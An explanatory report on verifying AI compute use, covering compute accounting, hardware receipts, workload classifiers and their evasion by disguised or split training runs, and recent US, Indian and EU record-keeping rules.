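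Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 of them a year. If each inspector checked 1,000, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The assumed number of chips may already be out of date, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Twice as many chips of the same speed would require about twice as many inspectors.

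### Adding up the declared uses

In compute accounting, the auditor estimates how much compute a site used in total, subtracts the amount that the verified declarations explain, and asks about the rest. Baker and colleagues use the term in this sense and propose the method as a way for countries to verify agreements on AI. Some other writers use the term for measuring one customer's compute.

Baker and colleagues want the measurements to come from sensors outside the chips, such as electricity meters on the equipment that supplies power to each server. An auditor can add these to existing data centres without trusting the chips' own security. The sensors would still need protection, because a provider could tamper with them and an auditor could use them for spying. The researchers suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design and take apart a random sample of the sensors to check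 them.

Their first option is to count the hours during which the chips were active, then calculate how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × achievable utilisation)

Suppose 1,000 H100s were active for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the provider declared a training run of 1.025 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic is about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour. If the auditor assumes that the best achievable utilisation is 40 percent, the declared run would have needed all 720,000 chip-hours. At 50 percent, it would have needed only 576,000, leaving 144,000 for the provider to explain.

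Either assumption can lead to a mistake. If the provider can achieve 50 percent and the auditor assumes 40, the provider can finish the declared run early and use the remaining 144,000 chip-hours for something else. If the provider is honest but achieves only 40 percent, an auditor who assumes 50 will suspect it of hiding a fifth of its computing. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high figure, which makes it harder to hide work but causes more false alarms.

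The second option is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use and compare that with the declared number. Training programs often repeat a calculation instead of storing its result, which complicates the comparison. If the declared model requires 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations and the estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁴, the difference could be ordinary repetition or a second workload. The auditor has to decide how much repetition to allow, and a dishonest provider can use any part of that allowance the declared run doesn't need for undeclared work.

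The third option is to compare the pattern of power use or data traffic over time with the pattern the declared workload should produce. This could help when a provider has found a more efficient way to train its model, because the new method might also change the pattern. But a provider might be able to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours and still produce the expected pattern.

A provider could also declare a program padded with useless instructions. When the auditor repeats part of the program, it will seem to need all the computing the provider declared. The provider could have run a version without the padding and used the saved time for other work. Inspecting the code would help, but padding may be difficult to find in a large program.

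### What a 2 percent gap can hide

Even when a comparison explains 98 percent of a site's chip-hours, the remaining 2 percent can be a great deal of computing. The table gives the amount for sites with different numbers of H100s, all active for a full year, assuming that the hidden work achieves 40 percent of peak speed.

| Size of the site | Chip-hours in a year | Unexplained 2 percent | Operations that could be hidden |
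|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 8.76 million | 175,200 | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10,000 H100s | 87.6 million | 1.75 million | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100,000 H100s | 876 million | 17.5 million | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

At the smallest site, the gap is not quite enough computing power to train GPT-3. At the middle site, it is about enough to train PaLM, and at the largest, it is nearly ten times that. A rule should therefore limit the gap in chip-hours or operations as well as in percent.

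The provider could create the gap at the largest site by running 2,000 undeclared chips all year, or by running about 24,000 for one month and declaring everything accurately for the other eleven. An auditor who compared the totals every month would easily notice the second method, because almost a quarter of that month's chip-hours would be missing. The first method would leave a gap of only 2 percent each month.

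Measuring a large site to within 2 percent is difficult even if nobody cheats. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that the rate of work varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day while it trained its Llama 3 model. They conclude that sensors outside the chips are best suited to cases where a relatively small fraction of undeclared compute is acceptable. Reducing the error further may require a sensor for every chip, which could mean making and installing millions of them.

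### Signed receipts from sealed hardware

Hardware that counted each workload's operations as they happened would leave less to estimate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the chip would pass through the guarantee processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its private signing key.

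These processors could produce a signed claim that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations. Suppose a customer trains a model on three devices, which count 4 × 10²³, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²³ operations. The devices exchange signed counts, add them up to get 9 × 10²³, and sign a statement that the total is below 10²⁴. A regulator can check the signature without learning the exact total or anything else about the model.

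Such a receipt would avoid much of the guesswork in compute accounting, but it would cover only the work done on sealed devices. The customer could do some of the training on ordinary chips, so the auditor would still need a list of all the chips. The auditor would also have to trust that the enclosure kept the key safe from the provider. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand attacks by governments, but acknowledge that early versions may have to compromise on security. They are confident that some version is feasible, but describe several technical problems that engineers would have to solve first.

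Because each method has its own weakness, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which record a sample of the data passing between chips
- sensors outside the chips, together with replay of declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Each layer in the RAND working paper is intended to detect violations without the others once fully developed. The paper is based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and the study did not build or test the technical layers. Some layers may also conflict with other security measures. For example, a network tap is useful only if the data is unencrypted or the auditor has the key, but NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts traffic between GPUs.

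Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them long before the sensors or sealed chips are ready. They could also reveal violations that a 2 percent measurement error would hide. People have to assign the 2,000 undeclared chips, keep them running for a year and leave them out of the provider's reports. An auditor can interview those people separately and compare their answers, or offer a reward and protection to anyone who comes forward. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well such programmes work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are to the provider.

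## Inferring the type of workload and detecting split workloads

Compute accounting depends on customers declaring their workloads, but those declarations may be wrong. If a customer rents 1,000 GPUs and says it is simulating the weather, the provider may want to check that it isn't training an AI model. Since providers promise not to look at customers' code or data, they have to infer the type of workload from measurements of the machines.

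### Signs of a training run

The simplest evidence of a workload's type is what the customer orders. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer asking for tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network was much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. They expected such a run to keep the chips calculating at a fairly constant rate, produce regular traffic patterns between machines, and exchange little data with the internet. Running a finished model (inference) usually involves more outside traffic because users send requests and receive answers.

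Training and inference also differ in power use. Each training step makes predictions (the forward pass), calculates how each weight should change (the backward pass), and updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as inference, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). During the update, the chip mostly waits for memory, which causes a brief dip in power. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), this dip was the clearest sign of training.

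None of these signs is conclusive alone. Ansari notes, for example, that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation. A provider therefore has to combine several signs, usually with a classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases into categories.

### From sensor readings to a label

Much of the early work used logs from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, released its records of processor, GPU and memory use, along with file-system logs and physical measurements. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, then invited other researchers to identify jobs from a labelled part of the data. Their own best classifier worked as follows:

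1. The researchers ran well-known AI models on the cluster and labelled each job by hand.
2. From each GPU, they took a minute of readings from seven sensors, which covered GPU and memory utilisation, free and used memory, two temperatures, and power. This gave 540 readings per sensor.
3. They put all the readings on a common scale, then calculated how much each sensor varied and how closely each pair of sensors varied together. Seven sensors have 21 pairs, so each recording became 28 numbers.
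4. They used 80 percent of the recordings to train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each ask a series of questions about the numbers and vote on a label. They tested it on the other 20 percent.

The third step multiplies each scaled power reading by the utilisation reading from the same moment, then adds the results. If three power readings are -1, 0 and 1, and the utilisation readings are also -1, 0 and 1, the total is 2, which means that power and utilisation rose together. If utilisation had fallen from 1 to -1 instead, the total would be -2.

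The classifier chose the correct label out of 26 93 percent of the time when it used a minute from the middle of each job, but only 82 percent when it used the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that programs look alike at first because they are all loading data. A provider should therefore wait until a job is past its startup phase before classifying it.

All 3,430 labelled jobs were AI training, and the labels were types of neural network. The 93 percent figure therefore measures how well the classifier distinguished one kind of AI model from another, not how well it could distinguish training from, say, a weather simulation. Nobody tried to deceive the classifier. Heim and colleagues add that researchers in this field mostly ran the labelled workloads themselves on a few types of hardware, so real customers' workloads are likely to vary more.

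### When the customer tries to hide the work

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested these classifiers against deliberate deception. Two papers published later that year did so.

| Study | Sample | Labels | Accuracy | Deception tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 jobs on one cluster | 26 types of neural network | 93% at best | No |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | Training or not | 98.2%, including disguised runs | Yes, 20 families of disguise |
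| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary recordings from one GPU | Training, inference or non-AI work | 97% | Yes, 680 further recordings of four disguises |

Rahman and Tajdari read nine of the chips' built-in counters once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the workload. Over five rounds, they designed new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. The original classifier detected between 6 and 96 percent of training under the first set of disguises. Once a classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every case. In the last round, the researchers designed disguises with full knowledge of the previous classifier, and a retrained classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of those it had not been trained on.

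Training spread over several GPUs was harder to hide, because the GPUs must also exchange data. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it even when the disguise was new. This is encouraging because all very large training runs use many GPUs. But the tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine, while a frontier run uses thousands.

These results depend on genuine counter readings. A provider can usually get them when it controls the hypervisor and the customer is the suspect. On a bare-metal machine, however, the customer may control the software that reports the counters. If the provider is the suspect, it can send an auditor invented figures. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the counters by clamping a sensor around the GPU's power cables. Their classifier could usually recognise training from five seconds of readings, even in AI models it had not seen before. The sensor, like other outside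 sensors, has to belong to the auditor.

The disguise that was hardest to detect in both studies hid small amounts of fine-tuning among other work. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and in this case it changed only a small fraction of the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught 48 to 88 percent of this fine-tuning when trained on only the other three disguises. They raised this to at least 98 percent by adding a rule that looked for the dip in power during an update. Because they designed the rule for this disguise, the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect a new one.

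The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, so processing the same data would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. Those extra chip-hours make the size of a large disguised run easier to notice, even though its type is harder to recognise.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if the workloads it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 workloads, of which 10 are training runs it must legally report. The classifier catches 95 percent of the reportable workloads and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will correctly flag about 10 workloads (0.95 × 10 = 9.5) and wrongly flag about 100 (0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9), so only about 9 percent of its flags will be correct.

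This classifier is 99 percent accurate. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness for this purpose. The share of flags that are correct depends much more on the false-alarm rate and on which workloads the provider checks.

| Workloads checked | Wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
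|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| All 10,000 | 5% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| The 200 largest | 1% | 9.5 | 1.9 | 83% |

The last row assumes that all 10 reportable workloads are among the 200 largest. Checking only those 200 removes nearly all the false alarms with the same classifier. Heim and colleagues recommend this kind of filter and warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high in practice because of what could happen to customers the provider wrongly reports.

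Published error rates also need converting into rates for whole workloads before a provider can use them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the 30-second periods in which no training took place. An hour contains 120 such periods, so if the errors were independent, a harmless one-hour job would have about a 98 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The errors are probably not independent, because a job that looks like training in one period is likely to look like it in the next. A provider would have to decide how many suspicious periods justify flagging a workload, then measure the error rate for whole workloads.

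A flag should therefore prompt questions before a report. In the process Heim and colleagues outline, the provider first asks customers with enough capacity for a large training run how they intend to use it. The provider then compares the answer with the classifier's label and investigates further if the two disagree or the label is uncertain. Fenwick could explain its weather model and perhaps show the provider some results.

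### Splitting a run to stay below a threshold

Filtering by size works only if a large workload looks large. A developer could divide a training run into pieces that each fall below a reporting threshold, as people divide bank deposits to avoid reports to the authorities. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the term compute structuring for splitting or modifying a workload to avoid regulation. They consider three forms of it:

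- running the pieces one after another, perhaps with different accounts or providers
- running the pieces at the same time with several accounts or providers, which exchange updates to the model
- disguising training as another kind of work

The paper concludes that a detection scheme would probably work against all three. It analyzes scenarios and proposes algorithms, but reports no experiment or trial with a provider.

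The argument depends on five assumptions. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training. They can record each workload's computing and network use without reading the customer's data, they carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and they share information about large workloads with one another or with a central body. Finally, a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes much longer will be out of date.

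Seferis and Fist's first algorithm classifies individual workloads. If the customer declares that a workload is training, the algorithm classifies it as training. Otherwise, it compares the total number of operations, the number per second, and the speed of the network between machines with set thresholds. If all three exceed their thresholds, it labels the workload "training", and if only one or two do, "potentially training". A large weather simulation could easily get either label. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect few customers to be large enough to cause them.

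The second algorithm looks for pieces that belong together:

1. It collects a customer's suspicious workloads over every possible period.
2. It adds up the operations in workloads that ran one after another.
3. It adds up the operations in workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. It repeats the calculation for combinations of the two.
5. If any total, or any rate per second, exceeds its threshold, it marks the customer for inspection.

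Suppose the legal threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A customer performs 6 × 10²⁵ with one provider from January to March, then 5 × 10²⁵ with another from April to June. Neither provider sees a total above the threshold, but together they would see 1.1 × 10²⁶.

This customer's computing rate would reveal the work even sooner. Seferis and Fist want the rate threshold low enough that nobody could train a frontier model below it in less than three or four years. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ per second, or roughly 2,700 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. In January the customer was working at about seven times that rate, so the first provider could have flagged the work without hearing from the second. Running pieces one after another therefore seems the easiest form of splitting to detect.

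### Pooling customers' totals

Two providers can combine their totals for a customer only if they know they are serving the same one. Seferis and Fist suggest using identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. An ordinary hash of a company's registration number would not protect its privacy, because anyone could hash every number in the public register and look for a match. A central body could instead calculate the identifiers with a secret key.

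Reporting to a central body also seems better than having providers exchange records directly, since providers would then learn who their competitors' largest customers were. The body would have to group companies with the same owner, so it would depend on the quality of the KYC checks. It would also need every provider to calculate operations the same way, with the same assumptions about utilisation.

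According to Ansari, providers' existing records cover only their own machines, not those of other providers or developers' own computers. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the sharing they assume only partly exists, and consider this more a political problem than a technical one, especially across borders. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, thought that a run spread over several providers would be difficult to detect without shared information, and that work on KYC checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly.

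### How well the assumptions hold

It is reasonable to assume there are few providers when one company carries out a run in a large data centre. In 2024, Heim and colleagues named nine leading operators of very large data centres, though their list included companies such as Meta that mainly use their own computing. If the run is split into pieces, many more providers could host a piece.

Training in several places used to be impractical because the machines had to exchange updates after nearly every step. New methods let each group of machines work for longer between exchanges. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, volunteers or other contributors supply the machines, and no central organisation coordinates them. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025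 that no project had yet become fully decentralised.

Seferis and Fist's algorithm is better suited to distributed training, because it starts with a customer and looks for that customer's workloads, but hundreds of separate contributors might have no customer in common. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. The project also ran a few machines of its own, so an investigator could at least have questioned the people running it.

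Seferis and Fist relied on experiments with models of up to a billion weights, and doubted whether the methods would work for much larger ones. *Covenant-72B* (2026) has since reported training a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, in a run that anyone could join. The model was broadly competitive with similar-sized models trained in data centres, although differences in training data make the comparison inexact.

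These runs are still small by the standards of existing rules. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of a 10²⁶ threshold. The Agora run used about 2.6 × 10²², by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token of text. But Rahman found in a simulation that distributed training could exceed existing thresholds on clusters too small for any proposed registration rule. The simulation extrapolates well beyond the published runs, and its figures are most uncertain for the largest models.

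A more serious weakness is that the scheme relies on the pieces exchanging enough data to notice. Seferis and Fist argue that the exchange would remain large and regular enough even if new methods reduced it a thousandfold. They also treat any outside traffic during training as suspicious. But companies that openly train in several data centres produce such traffic too, so a provider would need declarations to tell an authorised run from a hidden one. Kryś and colleagues think that developers could probably mask the pattern, and Rahman thinks that monitoring internet traffic would probably be ineffective against a determined developer. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the pieces needed to exchange almost no data, and that splitting the work into many small pieces would make detection harder.

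The time limit holds up better. Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run that makes sense before a later run, with better chips and software and more money, would overtake it:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. The current rates are about 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which gives 0.375 years, or four and a half months. Rahman estimates that the rates would be 0.058, 0.405 and 0.030 if an international agreement slowed progress sharply, which gives about two years. Such an agreement would therefore give a developer more time to train in secret. A rate threshold based on three or four years would still account for this extra time, but one based on today's typical run of about 100 days would not.

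The thresholds would also need regular revision. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with about 3.7 × 10²⁴, and a provider still using the old threshold would miss it.

Seferis and Fist's conclusion seems sound for a single company that rents from a few large providers, as long as those providers share their records. It is much less convincing for training spread over many small sites. For those cases, Rahman recommends tracking the chips themselves, limiting the computing power and memory of unregistered clusters, and encouraging whistleblowers.

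### Small workloads that cause harm

Measuring a workload's size does little to identify harmful workloads that are small. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning can cheaply remove the safety training from openly available AI models. Seferis and Fist list this as a case that their scheme does not cover. Such fine-tuning would fall far below any threshold designed for frontier training, and small fine-tuning jobs were also the hardest for the classifiers to recognise.

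A provider could label a workload correctly and still not know its purpose. An American order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A customer with 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could reach that threshold in about three days. The provider might be able to tell from power and memory readings that the chips were training a model, but Heim and colleagues found no way for it to verify the type of training data without seeing the customer's code or data.

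The same is true of running a finished model. The chips do much the same arithmetic whether a customer asks the model to find flaws in the customer's own software or in a hospital's. In the attack on Hugging Face, readings from the GPUs could not have shown whether OpenAI's agents were attacking a practice target or a real company.

If a provider lowered its thresholds to include small workloads, false alarms would soon overwhelm it. With a million workloads, 10 of them harmful, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones would produce about 10,000 false flags, and it might not recognise the harmful ones at all. For small workloads, usage records are more useful after somebody has noticed a problem by other means, as staff did in the bitcoin case.

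## What existing laws require

Several governments already require companies to record part of what a tracing system would need. Some laws concern customers' identities, others chip capacity, and others events in a computer or an AI system. None of the laws in the table requires a complete usage record.

| Law or proposal | Who keeps the record | Subject | How long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
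| US rule on remote access (in force) | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | Customers' identity and ownership, and capacity | Five years, under general export rules | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) |
| US proposal of January 2024 (not in force) | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Customers' identity, and estimated use for some training runs | Two years after the account's last use or closure | Commerce Department |
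| Indian directions of 2022 (in force) | Companies, data centres and cloud providers | System events, and customers' identity | 180 days for logs, five years for customer details | CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Developers and users of the AI system | The AI system's events | At least six months | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, large models (in force) | Developers | Estimated use for training | No general period in the Act, but ten years under a voluntary code | European Commission |
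| China's Cybersecurity Law (in force) | Network operators | Users' identity, and network events | At least six months for logs | Police and other authorities |

### The American rule on remote access

US export controls used to cover AI chips but generally not their rental. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could therefore apparently rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips.

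On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting public comments. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence from the agency for certain supplies of advanced chips to data centres abroad. A supplier needs one if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered in a listed country or whose ultimate parent is. The list, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives in full, consists of Macau and 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

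The rule does not seem to apply to a data centre inside the United States that rents chips to the same Chinese company, because nobody has exported those chips.

### Twelve million TPP in H100s

The licence requirement begins when the data centre provides access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of chip capacity in US export rules. To calculate it, a supplier multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. The main version of the H100 has a peak of about 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic:

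1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

In 16-bit arithmetic, the speed halves and the number of bits doubles, so the result is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can provide up to 757 H100s without a licence under this rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 750 from the news site TechCrunch. The law firm WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued and BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence as a low-volume order. The new rule formally repeals it.

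TPP measures capacity, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A company from a listed country that rented 800 H100s for one day would use 19,200 chip-hours and seemingly trigger the requirement, while one that rented 700 for a year would use 6.1 million chip-hours and stay below the threshold.

The threshold applies to linked data centres as well as single ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres are those whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, it has access to 800, so the operator needs a licence. If the sites are not linked, each is well below the threshold. The rule does not make clear whether an operator must also add up the capacity of unrelated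 customers, such as two Chinese companies with 400 chips each.

An operator could therefore change its legal position by changing its network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they provide to customers from listed countries. Separation could help a company comply, but it could also help one that wants to keep each site below 758 chips.

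### What a supplier has to ask

According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier also can't protect itself by asking no questions. It must "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

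The questions also cover the customer's own customers. If a data centre in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to a German company, which uses them to train a model for a company headquartered in Shenzhen, the rule's introduction treats this as providing compute for the Chinese company. The same applies if the German company merely supplies the Chinese company with models. The data centre's records would show only a German customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer therefore expects some data centres to rewrite their contracts to make customers disclose whom they serve.

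A licence may also become necessary long after delivery. If the Norwegian data centre rents its chips to local universities and later gives 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, even though the chips haven't moved. The data centre must then get a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that suppliers who ship chips without a licence must warn the recipients of this requirement in specified circumstances.

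Data centres that already provided this much compute to such companies and want to continue must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. BIS will decide each case individually, and data centres that continue without a licence face "future export restrictions". But this part of the rule does not define a "significant" volume of compute, and WilmerHale notes that it does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

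BIS also claims that an October 2023 control already covered some of these rentals. It says exporters needed a licence if a company from a listed country was buying the chips, directly or indirectly, or would be the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's compute. A company renting 300 of a data centre's 500 H100s would meet that test while using less than half the new threshold. Morrison Foerster calls these claims about past rentals contestable, but BIS encourages companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. To find out whether they broke it, companies may need several years of allocation records that they did not keep.

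### Reports, but no usage log

The rule introduces two kinds of report. The first concerns commercial recommender systems, such as programs that suggest products in an online shop. A data centre can provide compute exclusively for these systems without a licence if the supplier reports the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out. A system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify. Katten advises companies to confirm that they can use this exception, because another passage in the rule's introduction suggests they would need a licence after 90 days.

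The second report concerns chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These exports now require a licence because BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but the exporter must then report each month's transactions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the report contains, including the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

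Neither report includes processor time, chip-hours or FLOP. BIS's outline of the rule describes licences, customer checks and reports but no usage log, and the law firms' detailed accounts mention neither a log nor a required system design. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says companies will have to devise their own way to measure aggregate TPP for all their customers. Katten's own advice is to track the compute allocated to each group of related customers across linked sites.

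For this purpose, a database of which chips the operator assigned to which customer is enough. The operator doesn't need to know which programs ran, and its kernels don't have to record anything. But if the operator leaves a customer out, the rule requires no second measurement that would expose the omission.

Other recent measures take the same approach. A January 2026 rule on selling chips to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. Malaysia may go somewhat further. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. The power figures could help an inspector find a site using far more chips than it declared.

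### The 2024 proposal for American cloud providers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered data centres inside the United States as well. It drew partly on the 2021 executive order that Egan and Heim hoped to build on, and partly on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. It would have applied to US companies that rent out processing, storage or networks, and to foreign resellers of their services.

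The proposed rule would have required providers to find out which customers were foreign and verify those customers' identities. For each foreign customer, providers would have had to record a name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, along with the internet addresses used to reach the account and the date and time of each access. They would have had to keep these records for two years after the account was last used or closed, and certify to the department every year that their identity checks met the requirements.

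The second part would have required providers to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large AI model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The report would have been due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it. It would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates of the training run, and the main type of AI chip. The department left the exact technical definition of such a model to a later notice.

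This proposal came closer to a usage record than the 2026 rule does, because it would have linked a customer to a particular run and an amount of computation. But the amount was an uncertain estimate of FLOP, and the provider could have supplied it without changing its operating systems. The access records would also have identified only the account, so they might have shown that someone at Fenwick connected at 09:00, but not that Kimber started a simulation at 09:05.

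President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order remained, but the department appears never to have issued a final rule. US law now seems to require more information about a Chinese company that rents chips in Norway than about one that rents them in Virginia.

### India's directions on logs and customers

India has gone further in requiring logs from ordinary computers. In April 2022, CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, ordered companies, government bodies, data centres and online service providers to turn on logging for all their information and communications systems. They must store the most recent 180 days of logs securely and give them to CERT-In when reporting an incident or when ordered to. They must also synchronise their clocks with official time servers, which makes it easier to match logs from different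 machines.

A second duty applies to data centres, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual servers, and virtual private network (VPN) services, which hide a user's internet address by relaying the connection. They must record customers' verified names and contact details, the dates of hire, the internet addresses assigned to them, the purpose of the hire, and who owns the customer. They must keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves, ten times as long as the logs of what happened on the machines.

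The directions do not define a standard set of kernel events or require companies to record how much compute was used. CERT-In's later guidance gives examples, such as logs from firewalls, databases and remote logins, but how much a company records still depends heavily on the settings it chooses. By the estimates in the section on recording what ran, 180 days of system calls from one machine running a busy web application would take up about 57 TB with `auditd`, while a log of 100,000 program starts a day would take up only 36 GB over the same period.

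Providers objected strongly. On 18 May 2022, CERT-In explained that companies could store logs abroad if they could still produce them, and that the customer-record duty did not apply to VPNs companies run for their own staff. Eleven industry associations from several countries still wrote to the agency on 26 May to complain about the log requirement, the customer records and a six-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The agency later gave small businesses, and providers that had to verify customers' details, until 25 September 2022 to comply.

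Several VPN companies moved their servers out of India instead of complying. ExpressVPN was the first, in June 2022, followed by Surfshark, NordVPN and Proton VPN. ExpressVPN said it had designed its servers so that they could not log what users did. It continued to offer Indian internet addresses through servers in Singapore and the United Kingdom. Companies could also move GPUs abroad to avoid a law on compute records, since customers can use a GPU in another country almost as easily as one at home, but moving thousands of GPUs costs much more than moving a few VPN servers.

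### Two separate duties in the EU

The logging requirement and the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act apply to different things. The logging requirement covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applications. Developers must build these systems so that they can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system's performance after release, and check how it operates in use. The developer and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can demand access to them.

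The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For these systems, the log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Like a usage record, this log lists people and times, but it contains no measure of compute. The AI system also generates the log itself, so the log would not show someone running a mining program on the same machine.

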